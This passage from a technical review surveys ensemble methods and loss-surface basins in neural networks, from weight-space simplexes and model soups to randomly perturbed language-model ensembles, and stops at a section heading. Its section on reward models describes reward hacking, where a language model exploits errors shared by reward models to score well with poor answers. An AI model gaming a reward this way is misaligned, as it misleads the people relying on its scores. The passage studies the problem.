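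Larger ensembles proved harder. Wortsman and colleagues trained simplexes, which extend a line to a triangle, a tetrahedron and so on. They drew six networks at random from a simplex with six corners and found, to their surprise, that this ensemble was less accurate than two networks from opposite ends of a line. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a prediction changes linearly across a simplex with $m$ corners, where it takes the values $u_1,\dots,u_m$. For a network drawn uniformly from the simplex, with mixing weights $\lambda_i$, the variance of the prediction is

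$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i u_i\Big)=\frac{1}{m+1}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(u_i-\bar u)^2,$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of the corner values. Random draws from a six-cornered simplex would then have only a seventh of the variance found among its corners. Most of a simplex lies far from its corners, and most of the diversity is at the corners. An ensemble made of the six corners themselves would be the better test of how much the region holds.

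Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, grow a simplex outwards from a network that has already finished training. They add one corner at a time and train it to minimise

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathcal{L}(\phi_h)-\lambda\log V(S),$$

where the $\phi_h$ are $H=5$ networks drawn at random from the simplex $S$, $V(S)$ is its volume, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method favours a larger one. The first term keeps the loss low throughout the simplex, and the second stops the corners from collapsing onto each other. On CIFAR-10 each new corner takes 10 epochs, compared with 200 for training a network.

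Networks within such a simplex can compute visibly different functions. In a toy problem that required an eight-layer network to separate two interleaved spirals, networks sampled from one tetrahedron all fitted the training points nearly perfectly but placed the boundary between the spirals differently. Random sampling around trained classifiers had produced little diversity of this kind.

The best-known result of Benton and colleagues does not show that one simplex can replace three separate training runs. They report that their ensembles beat deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, where expanding each of three VGG-16 networks into a triangular simplex in weight space reduced the error from about 6.2% to 5.7%. The three networks were trained independently, so the comparison shows that sampling within a region improves an ensemble that already spans several regions. Some of the benefit may also come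 from better individual networks.

They also joined two independently trained VGG-16 networks by forming a simplex from each one and a shared set of connecting networks. The combined simplexes kept a substantial volume with up to ten connecting networks, then collapsed when more were added. All the networks they sampled from the simplexes had training accuracy above 98%. The low-loss region between two separately trained networks therefore has at least ten dimensions and is much broader than a narrow tunnel around a single curved path.

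### Star-shaped solution sets

Connecting networks of this kind make it harder to say where one basin ends and another begins, as does the bend in a one-bend path. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of 50 networks spaced evenly along such a path between two 164-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100. The error was 21.03%, lower than that of the two endpoints alone and nearly equal to the 21.01% of three independent networks. Three sets of weights define the path, so the bend in effect served as a third member, even though it shared a basin with each endpoint.

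A set is star-shaped if it has a centre from which a straight line to any other point stays inside the set. For example, the solutions of $w_1w_2=0$ form two crossing lines. Straight lines from the origin to every other solution stay in the set, but the straight line from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ leaves it. Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, conjecture that the solutions found by stochastic gradient descent form a star-shaped set, up to reordering of neurons. This claim is weaker than the permutation conjecture, under which any two solutions can be connected by a straight line within the set, and should hold for narrower networks.

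The centre is a network trained to have low loss along the straight lines between it and each of 50 independently trained networks. Each training step picks one of the 50 and a random point on the line to it, then updates the centre using the gradient at that point. Once per epoch, the method reorders the neurons of the 50 networks to match the centre's current weights.

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the resulting centre had essentially no barrier to any of the 50. The harder test used five new networks that had played no part in the search:

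| Network and dataset | Barrier between two ordinary networks | Barrier from centre to new network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.383 | 0.078 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 2.905 | 0.756 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 6.920 | 3.735 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 5.948 | 2.794 |

The barriers in both columns are those left after matching neurons. The centre always has the lower barrier, but that barrier approaches zero only on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the centre fits the training data poorly, with a loss of 1.38 compared with 0.71 for an ordinary network. Using more networks in the search kept lowering the barriers, with no sign of levelling off at 50, so better centres may exist. Sonthalia and colleagues stress that the conjecture is unproven and that many of the barriers are well above zero. *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes* (2024) proves that star-shaped connectivity holds almost surely for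 linear networks that are wide enough.

If the conjecture is right, every member of a deep ensemble shares a basin with the centre, but the members remain separated from one another and keep all their differences in prediction. The centre does not replace the ensemble. A centre trained to be accurate on its own reached 78.4% on CIFAR-100, above the 77.3% of an ordinary network but below the 81.3% achieved by averaging the predictions of the 50 networks used to train it.

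### Ensembles tied to one network

Two studies from 2026 look at methods designed to keep every member close to a single network. Neither reports loss barriers between members in its main experiments, so they are evidence about diversity near one network and only indirectly about basins.

BatchEnsemble's members share one set of weights and differ only in how they rescale each layer's inputs and outputs. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* compared four such members with four independent networks, using ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. BatchEnsemble reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 94.1% for a single network and 95.2% for the deep ensemble. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between members' predictions was 0.002 for BatchEnsemble and 0.037 for the deep ensemble. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the values were 0.010 and 0.277. Even dropout, applied to one trained network, produced about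 ten times as much divergence as BatchEnsemble on both datasets.

The shared basin may not be the cause, since the rescaling gives each member very little freedom compared with a full set of weights, and nothing in the training pushes members apart. The earlier, more favourable results for BatchEnsemble came from larger networks trained for longer, so these figures may not hold at every scale.

Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, starts with a finished network and takes the opposite approach, making large random changes and then repairing them. The method perturbs the weights of one hidden layer, so that the layer's output for input $x$ changes from $h(x)$ to $\tilde h(x)$. It then refits the next layer, originally $W_0$ and $b_0$, to undo the damage on a sample of the training data:

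$$\min_{W,b}\;\sum_{x}\big\lVert W\tilde h(x)+b-(W_0h(x)+b_0)\big\rVert^2+\lambda\big(\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2+\lVert b-b_0\rVert^2\big).$$

The last term keeps the repaired layer close to the original. Each new perturbation gives another member. Members agree on inputs like the training sample because the repair works there. On other inputs, the perturbation may have effects that could not be predicted from the sample, and the repair does not remove them, much as in the straight valley of a linear model.

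The results on CIFAR-10 match this design. Averaging the members gave an accuracy of 95.6%, about the same as a single network, while a deep ensemble of five reached 96.6%. But the members were slightly better than the deep ensemble at flagging unfamiliar images. Quint measured the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. For images from similar datasets it was 91.6%, compared with 91.1% for the deep ensemble, and for very different images it was 95.1%, compared with 94.6%. Training the original network took 8,010 seconds, and building the members took at most about 100 more.

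Quint also tested networks that predict the motion of simulated robots, in 11 environments. When the robots moved at random instead of following a trained policy, Perturb and Correct gave the best probabilities of the six methods in eight environments. It did badly on the humanoid robot. In a separate set of runs on that robot, it ranked unfamiliar motion as more uncertain than familiar motion only 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

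The members probably share a basin, since they differ from the original network in only a few layers and behave almost identically on its training data. This is a guess, because the layers at points on the straight line between two members have not been repaired, so the loss could rise there. If they do share a basin, an ensemble within one basin can match a deep ensemble at recognising unfamiliar images without improving accuracy on familiar ones, and the two tasks require different amounts of diversity.

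## Fine-tuned ensembles that share one pretrained model

Many networks in practical use start from a pretrained model instead of random weights. Someone pretrains a network on a large general dataset, and others fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. Pretraining usually takes far more compute than fine-tuning, so the members of a fine-tuned ensemble normally all start from a single pretrained checkpoint. They begin with the same weights, apart from a new final layer, and on image tasks they usually finish in the same basin. The practical question is whether the ensemble would gain anything if its members left that basin.

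### A shared basin by default

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned ResNet50 networks pretrained on ImageNet on four kinds of images: chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. On the straight line between two fine-tuned networks, they generally found no barrier, and some points did slightly better than the ends. For photographs, test error in the region around the two networks averaged 21.1%, with an average deviation of less than 0.4 percentage points. Networks of the same design trained on these tasks from random weights had the usual barriers between them.

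Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned networks make similar mistakes, but their counts are mixed. On clip art, only one of two fine-tuned networks was correct on 1,203 test images, compared with 1,631 for two networks trained from scratch. But the fine-tuned networks also made far fewer mistakes in total, and each avoided about 16% of the other's mistakes, compared with about 13% for the networks trained from scratch. Relative to their error rates, the two networks in one basin therefore differed slightly more than the two in separate basins. On chest X-rays, by contrast, the fine-tuned networks shared a larger part of their mistakes on all five diagnoses. Each comparison involves a single pair, and the counts leave out images that both networks got wrong in different ways, so they can show only that networks in a shared basin don't necessarily make more similar mistakes.

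### Staying in the pretrained basin or leaving it

Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) ran a much more careful comparison in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*. They used ten ResNet50 checkpoints pretrained on ImageNet, five supervised and five self-supervised, and fine-tuned each one five times on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN-397, a dataset of scene photographs. From these networks they built two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a single-checkpoint ensemble, all the members come from the same pretrained checkpoint, while in a five-checkpoint ensemble each comes from a different one. Both kinds use the same pool of fine-tuned networks, so their members are equally accurate on average and any difference between the ensembles must come from diversity.

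The members of a single-checkpoint ensemble had no significant barriers between them. Sadrtdinov and colleagues developed StarSSE, a variant of snapshot ensembles, to search the basin more widely. It fine-tunes one network as usual, then trains copies of it separately, each for one more learning-rate cycle. The table gives ensemble accuracy in percent and uses StarSSE's best settings, which kept its members in the basin.

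| Pretraining and task | Single checkpoint | StarSSE | Five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, CIFAR-10 | 97.52 | 97.39 | 97.69 |
| Supervised, CIFAR-100 | 85.65 | 86.30 | 86.82 |
| Supervised, SUN-397 | 62.23 | 64.20 | 64.65 |
| Self-supervised, CIFAR-10 | 97.97 | 98.06 | 98.14 |
| Self-supervised, CIFAR-100 | 87.33 | 87.63 | 88.10 |
| Self-supervised, SUN-397 | 65.77 | 66.37 | 67.04 |

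Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately always scored higher than those sharing one checkpoint, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. On CIFAR-100 with self-supervised pretraining, a typical member scored 85.96%. Averaging members from one checkpoint added 1.4 points, and averaging across five checkpoints added 2.1. The single-checkpoint ensemble therefore achieved 64% of the five-checkpoint gain. That share was 50% on CIFAR-100 with supervised pretraining and 53% on SUN-397 with self-supervised pretraining. Lion and colleagues found similar shares for branched ensembles trained from scratch.

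The shares are surprisingly high given how much training the members have in common. The self-supervised networks made 1,000 passes through ImageNet, which is more than a billion image presentations, and then had about 1.25 million during fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. By this count, they shared about 99.9% of their training. The formula that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to branched language models predicts that such networks would keep only about 14% of their diversity. However, that formula describes runs that keep the same task after the split, whereas these members learned the target task separately. Diversity therefore seems to depend more on what the members learned together than on how long they trained together.

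StarSSE kept more of the gain. On CIFAR-100 it kept 74% with supervised pretraining and 86% with self-supervised pretraining, and on SUN-397 it kept 88% with self-supervised pretraining. Much of the apparent disadvantage of a shared basin therefore came from ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't explore the basin very far. On CIFAR-10 with supervised pretraining, however, StarSSE did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

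Sadrtdinov and colleagues then tried to leave the basin by fine-tuning a network and training it through four more learning-rate cycles, each with four times the usual peak rate and number of epochs. Barriers appeared between the first and last networks. The next table compares this method with the others on CIFAR-100 after self-supervised pretraining. Diversity here is the disagreement between two members divided by the higher of their error rates.

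| Ensemble | Average member accuracy | Diversity | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single checkpoint, ordinary fine-tuning | 85.96% | 0.66 | 87.33% |
| StarSSE, inside the basin | 85.79% | 0.72 | 87.63% |
| Long cycles, out of the basin | 82.52% | 0.81 | 85.60% |
| Five checkpoints | 85.96% | 0.80 | 88.10% |

The networks that left the basin were as diverse as separately pretrained ones, and ensembling them raised accuracy by 3.1 points. But each had lost so much accuracy that the ensemble still did worse than a single ordinary network. With every cycle, test accuracy fell while training accuracy rose or stayed at its maximum, so the networks were overfitting the small dataset and losing the benefit of pretraining. When the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the first fine-tuned network, the same long cycles produced members with 85.65% accuracy and an ensemble with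 87.26%.

The barrier itself probably did not hurt these networks, because separately pretrained networks normally lie in different basins and were just as accurate as those that shared a checkpoint. Good solutions exist in other basins, but fine-tuning on the target task alone did not reach them. Sadrtdinov and colleagues do not settle whether a better method could leave the basin without this loss of accuracy.

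They also tested samplers that start from one fine-tuned network. SWAG, a Laplace approximation and Benton and colleagues' simplexes produced diversities of 0.34 to 0.37, about half that of repeated fine-tuning inside the same basin. Fort and colleagues' samplers may also have missed diversity available within a basin.

### Text classifiers that fall into separate basins

Fine-tuned language models do not always share a basin. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that basins can reflect what a network has learned. The study used 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained checkpoint and differed only in the random initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

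To sort the copies into basins, Juneja and colleagues defined a convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two networks:

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{\phi,\psi\,\in\,[\theta_A,\theta_B]} B(\phi,\psi).$$

Here $[\theta_A,\theta_B]$ is the line segment between the two networks, and $B$ measures how far the loss rises above a straight line between its values at $\phi$ and $\psi$. Grouping the networks by this gap produced a large cluster and a small one of 12 networks. Networks in the same cluster were well connected, and barriers separated the clusters.

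The clusters had similar average accuracies on ordinary test sentences, 84.4% and 83.9%, but differed much more on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect networks that rely on shortcuts. For example, "the lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "the judge thanked the lawyer", although both sentences contain the same words. On pairs like this, the large cluster averaged 30.1% and the small one 9.6%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. Networks in the small cluster seem to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the large one seem to take some account of grammar.

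These were probably not permuted copies of similar networks. When Juneja and colleagues applied the matching methods of Ainsworth and colleagues to units within each attention head, the best match left every unit where it was. Longer training did not bring the clusters together either. On QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, networks near the boundary sometimes moved into the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further into it.

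Even here, most of the variation lies within basins. HANS scores had a standard deviation of 11.0 points in the large cluster and 3.3 points in the small one. With 88 networks in one and 12 in the other, the variance of the scores splits into

$$\underbrace{0.88\times0.12\times(30.1-9.6)^2}_{\text{between clusters}\;\approx\;44}\;+\;\underbrace{0.88\times11.0^2+0.12\times3.3^2}_{\text{within clusters}\;\approx\;108}.$$

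The clusters thus explain about 29% of the variance in overall scores, so most of the difference in this behaviour is not explained by a network's basin. The figure is only a rough indication of $\beta$, the share of run-to-run variance in predictions that lies between basins, because it is not based on predictions for single sentences.

The pattern was weaker on other tasks. On QQP, the clusters had similar F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) on a diagnostic set, at 0.436 and 0.424. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, only one of 48 networks was separate from the rest, though it did better than all the others on sentences from unfamiliar sources. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters. Training BERT's new final layer first and the other layers afterwards removed most of the clustering. Distance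 in weight space also predicted the networks' behaviour very well, so the barriers may be a by-product of how far apart the networks ended up.

An ensemble that mixed the clusters would be more diverse, but not necessarily better. If 12% of runs fall into the small cluster, about 47% of randomly drawn five-member ensembles will include at least one of its networks. On sentence pairs like those in HANS, that network would usually move the averaged prediction toward the wrong label. Juneja and colleagues did not build ensembles, so their experiment links basins to different behaviour but does not show that mixing basins improves an ensemble.

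Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) argue more generally, in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, that two networks use dissimilar mechanisms if they are not linearly connected. They call networks mechanistically similar if their predictions are unaffected by the same changes to the input, so a network that ignores the background of a photograph differs in mechanism from one that relies on it. Copies of one network with their neurons reordered are an exception, but this matters less for copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint, which usually keep their neurons in the same order.

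The argument also doesn't support the claim that diversity requires different basins. A barrier between two networks would be a sign that they use different mechanisms, but networks without a barrier between them could still differ in this way. The finding that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a network's mechanisms unchanged is more worrying for shared-start ensembles. If the pretrained model relies on a misleading cue, every member may inherit that reliance, and averaging cannot remove it. Lubana and colleagues developed a fine-tuning method that uses connectivity to change a chosen mechanism.

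### Averaging weights in place of predictions

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation per prediction as a single network. If its members share a basin, one can instead average their weights into a single network, called a model soup, and run it once.

A short calculation shows when the two kinds of averaging agree. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the members' weights and $d_m=\theta_m-\bar\theta$ the distance of member $m$ from it, as a vector. Expanding each member's output $f(x,\theta_m)$ around $\bar\theta$ and averaging over the members gives

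$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f(x,\theta_m) = f(x,\bar\theta)+\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} d_m^\top H\,d_m+\dots,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The first-order terms cancel because the $d_m$ add up to zero. The remaining difference grows roughly with the square of the distance between members. It also depends on curvature, which is zero in a linear model.

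*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) uses this approximation to extend the bias-variance account to averaged weights. The expected error of a model soup is approximately

$$\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}+\text{locality}.$$

The first three terms are the same as for an ensemble, so diversity helps a soup too. The locality term grows as the members move apart in weight space, and the approximation stops working when they are too far apart. A soup therefore needs members that differ in their predictions but stay close in their weights, while an ordinary ensemble has no limit on the distance between members.

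Sadrtdinov and colleagues observed both sides of this trade-off. For ordinary fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-100, averaging predictions improved accuracy by over a percentage point compared with a single network, but averaging weights into a soup gave no improvement. These networks had no significant barrier between them, so networks in the same basin can be diverse enough to improve an ensemble without improving a soup. StarSSE's networks lay in a more convex part of the basin, and with self-supervised pretraining their soup matched the accuracy of their ensemble with a fifth of the computation per prediction. Averaging the weights of networks that had left the basin did not produce a useful soup.

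On CIFAR-100 images corrupted by effects such as noise and compression, the StarSSE soup did better than both its own ensemble and the ensemble of ordinary fine-tuned networks. Averaging weights takes less compute than averaging predictions, and on such images it can evidently work better too.

Soups tend to be less successful for text classifiers. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the average may land on a barrier between two clusters. Lee and Ngo (2025), in *On Defining Neural Averaging*, make a similar point about networks in general. They rewrite the soup of $N$ networks as

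$$\theta_{\text{soup}}=\theta_0-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\theta_0-\theta_i),$$

where $\theta_0$ is any starting point. Each difference $\theta_0-\theta_i$ then acts like a gradient that pulls the weights towards network $i$, and the soup is the result of one plain descent step. They expect this to work when the networks lie in one roughly bowl-shaped region and to break down when they are scattered over distant regions. Replacing the plain step with several steps of an adaptive optimiser gave better averages of vision transformers, without using any training data. The argument about regions is an intuition, however, and not a proof.

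### Reward models and the choice of random seed

Developers often train a language model to produce answers that get high scores from a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people would like them. The language model can exploit errors in the reward model to get high scores for poor answers, which is known as reward hacking. Averaging the scores of several reward models should make this harder, because when one model overrates an answer, the others may not.

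Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared reward-model ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Both kinds generalised better than a single reward model, and the ensembles with different pretraining seeds did best. This result agrees with the image experiments of Sadrtdinov and colleagues and is ambiguous in the same way, because a new pretraining seed changes both the basin and the features a network learns.

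Neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found flaws that every member shared, so the language model could exploit them whatever the other members contributed. Suppose that member $m$ gives an answer the score

$$r_m = r^* + b + \varepsilon_m,$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error common to all members and $\varepsilon_m$ is an independent error with mean zero. Averaging shrinks only the last term, so training steers the language model towards answers for which $b$ is large. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a formal version of this result. If the members' errors are independent and unbiased, a growing ensemble leads to the language model that the true reward would have produced. If they share a bias, it leads to the one that the biased average reward would produce.

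Varying the pretraining seed turns part of $b$ into independent error, which averaging can reduce. Errors from the shared preference data or a common design remain. Reward models pretrained separately would normally lie in separate basins, but they still shared errors, so separate basins do not guarantee the kind of diversity this application needs.

### Singular value ensembles

Fine-tuning every weight of a large language model several times is expensive, and storing all the copies takes a lot of memory. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, let members differ in only a tiny fraction of their weights. Any weight matrix $W$ can be factored as

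$$W=U\Sigma V^\top,$$

where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the singular vectors, and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values. Each pair of singular vectors links a direction in a layer's input to a direction in its output, and the singular value sets the strength of that link. The method freezes $U$ and $V$ and gives each member its own singular values, bias terms and final layer. The members start with random changes of about 1% to the pretrained singular values, then train on the target task.

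Eight such members added 1% to BERT's parameter count, compared with 700% for eight separate networks. This saves memory but little computation, because each member must still process every input. A weighted average of the members' matrices has the same form, with averaged singular values, so joint connectivity would be easy to test. Turkoglu and colleagues focus on accuracy and uncertainty instead, so it is unclear whether the members share a basin.

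The following table gives the percentage accuracy of four-member ensembles of image classifiers. For each dataset, all the networks start from the same pretrained vision transformer, so the members of the ordinary ensemble also share a starting point.

| Dataset | One network, all weights | Ensemble, all weights | One network, singular values | Ensemble, singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 86.3 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 95.4 |
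| CIFAR-100 | 82.1 | 85.4 | 82.6 | 85.6 |
| DTD (textures) | 60.2 | 65.4 | 78.4 | 79.5 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 81.4 | 89.2 | 87.2 | 90.1 |

Singular value ensembles were more accurate than ordinary ensembles on all four datasets, mainly because their individual members were more accurate. On the texture images, tuning only the singular values raised a single network's accuracy by 18.2 points, and ensembling added another 1.1. On every dataset, the ordinary ensemble improved more over its single network than the singular value ensemble did. Better members also made up for a smaller ensemble gain in the distilled ensembles of Lion and colleagues.

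The members also differed very little. On CIFAR-100, their Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.007, compared with 0.110 for the ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-10 images, which neither ensemble had seen during fine-tuning, the values were 0.026 and 0.354. The restricted members were about 14 to 16 times less diverse, but their divergence rose by a slightly larger factor on the unfamiliar images (3.4, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary ensemble). Divergence separated familiar from unfamiliar images about equally well in both ensembles, so the absolute amount of diversity mattered less than which images it appeared on.

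Results for language models were more mixed. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a singular value ensemble of 16 LLaMA-2-7B members reached 85.8% accuracy, the same as an ordinary ensemble of three. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.8 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for the ordinary ensemble. This comparison is uneven because the ensembles differ in size; with four members, the singular value ensemble scored 84.9% and had a gap of 5.8 points. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, a singular value ensemble of eight scored 92.0%, compared with 93.2% for eight separately fine-tuned BERT networks, but its gap was again smaller, at 2.8 points against 4.7.

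The size of the initial random changes strongly affected both divergence and accuracy. On the flower images, four members that started with identical singular values remained identical and reached 90.8% accuracy. Changes of 1% gave a divergence of 0.039 and an accuracy of 94.8%. Changes of 10% raised the divergence to 0.106, but accuracy fell to 76.3%, far below a single network's.

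## Ensembles made by randomly perturbing a pretrained language model

Singular value ensembles make small random changes to a pretrained model and then train each member. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) skipped the training. They added random noise to a language model's weights thousands of times, kept the variants that did best on a small set of questions, and combined their answers by voting. Similar sampling around small image classifiers had produced either near-copies or worse networks. Sampling around language models produced large gains, although every member was close to the pretrained weights.

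### Guessing, selecting and voting

The method, called RandOpt, starts from the weights $\theta_0$ of a pretrained model, in most cases one that has also learned to follow instructions. Each variant has the weights

$$\theta_i=\theta_0+\sigma_i\varepsilon_i,$$

where every entry of $\varepsilon_i$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution and the noise scale $\sigma_i$ is 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003. In their main experiments, Gan and Isola drew 5,000 variants, scored each on 200 training questions and kept the best 50. All 50 then answer each test question, and the most common answer wins.

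The largest gain was on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver writes an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, rose from 10.8% to 63.6%. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) also lists the accuracy of the single best variant. GSM8K in the table is a set of school mathematics problems.

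| Model and task | Original model | Best single variant | Vote of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Countdown | 10.8% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Countdown | 10.0% | 10.4% | 58.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.8% | 74.4% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 79.8% | 80.4% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 79.8% | 81.4% | 87.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 82.9% | 83.2% | 89.5% |

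Most of the gain over the original models comes from voting. Averaged over five models and five tasks, the original models scored 41.9%, the best single variants 43.5% and the votes 56.3%. Weak members can form a strong ensemble here because their wrong answers are spread over many different answers. If 6 of 50 members find the right answer and no wrong answer occurs more than 5 times, the vote is right, although 88% of the members are wrong. Errors can spread out much less in an image classifier with ten classes, because each image has only nine possible wrong answers.

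### Density and specialisation

Gan and Isola explain these results by the surroundings of the pretrained weights, which they describe as a thicket of experts on different tasks. They measure how common the experts are by the solution density, the probability that a random variant beats the original model's score $s(\theta_0)$ by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m)=\Pr\big[s(\theta_0+\sigma\varepsilon)\ge s(\theta_0)+m\big].$$

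For Qwen2.5 models, the density rose with model size at every margin tested. Between the models with 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights, the share of variants that at least matched the original (a margin of zero) rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. This share includes variants that behave exactly like the original, so part of the rise could mean only that larger models tolerate noise better.

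Their second measure, spectral discordance, asks whether the same variants do well on every task. They ranked 500 variants on each of $J=7$ tasks and computed

$$\mathcal D=1-\frac{1}{J(J-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}C_{jk},$$

where $C_{jk}$ is the correlation between the rankings on tasks $j$ and $k$. The value is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. It also rose with model size, which Gan and Isola take as a sign that the variants are specialists. But rankings that reflected nothing except luck on a limited number of questions would be unrelated too, and would also give a value near 1. Nor is discordance the same as predictive diversity, since it compares scores on different tasks rather than answers to the same question.

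In a small experiment by Gan and Isola, the diversity of models near a solution depended on the variety of the training data. They trained a simple network to continue one-dimensional curves, then made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of it. When the network had been trained on several kinds of curve, the copies continued a test line in many different ways. The copies differed little when it had been trained only on straight lines, and none of them fitted well when it had not been trained at all.

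### Random biases on a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then tested how much of the noise was necessary. On Countdown, perturbing any single component in the first block of layers of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct recovered at least 85% of the gain. They then ran experiments with the network unchanged.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score before choosing the next. Dufour and colleagues left the model frozen and added a fixed random bias to these scores $\ell$:

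$$\ell_i=\ell+\sigma\varepsilon_i.$$

Member $i$ keeps the same bias for every token and every question, so its output always leans slightly toward the same tokens. Selection and voting work as before. A further comparison takes a vote, without selection, among several answers produced by ordinary random sampling from the unmodified model.

The results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, depend on the evaluation protocol. The original protocol cuts answers off at 1,024 tokens, while the newer one allows 2,048, which raises the unmodified model's accuracy.

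| Setting | Unmodified model | Weight noise | Output bias | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers; 5,000 weight variants, 1,000 biases | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| Longer answers; 1,000 of each | 63.3% | 74.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| Original protocol; 5,000 of each | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |

Dufour and colleagues ran the fairest test, the original protocol with equal budgets, for four models on seven tasks. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of the 28 model-task pairs. Output bias was better on three of the remaining pairs and worse on three.

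Ordinary sampling also did much better than in the original study. Gan and Isola reported that voting over samples gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only 12.8% on Countdown. Using their code and a sampling temperature of 0.7, Dufour and colleagues got 56.1%, slightly more than the 53.5% from weight noise. The original figure of 25.6% for Llama may be too low for the same reason, but Dufour and colleagues did not test that model. Selection still helped weaker models. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 24.9% with sampling, 33.2% with weight noise and 40.4% with output bias.

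Weight noise and output bias behave alike partly because small weight changes act mainly by shifting the token scores. Dufour and colleagues approximated the scores as a linear function of the weights and tested how well this predicted which tokens changed places at the top. The approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes at a noise scale of 0.001, but only 47.2% at 0.004.

A small shift can still change a whole answer, because once a member generates a different token, everything after it may differ. A long calculation has many points where this can happen. An image classifier, by contrast, makes only one prediction. When Dufour and colleagues perturbed a large vision model and refitted its final classifier for each variant, accuracy rose by at most one percentage point.

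### Luck, formatting and the most common class

Some of the apparent experts are just lucky. If a model's accuracy is 67%, its score on 200 questions has a standard error of up to 3.3 points. Among a few thousand equally good variants, the luckiest could therefore score about 11 points above the average. Dufour and colleagues found such a variant of OLMo, which gained 11 points on the Countdown questions used to select it but only 2.4 on the test.

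Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, drew 300 variants of each of 18 language models at several noise scales, kept the 20 per model that scored best on GSM8K, and rescored those on new questions. On average, 20% of the selected variants still improved on the original model, and in six models none did. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, searched near the original model, using earlier scores to decide which variant to try next. In one run on GSM8K, the top variants' scores rose from about 80% to 88% on the selection questions, while their test accuracy stayed near 68%.

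Real gains in accuracy may not come from better reasoning. Gan and Isola broke down Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's gains on GSM8K, using a checker that required both the right answer and the right format. They found that 19.0 percentage points came from correctly formatting answers the model had already got right, and 12.3 came from solving problems it had got wrong. Dufour and colleagues found that both perturbation methods raised the same model's score on classifying chemical reactions from 7.0% to 31.9%, which is exactly the score for always naming the most common class.

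### Noise scaled to the architecture

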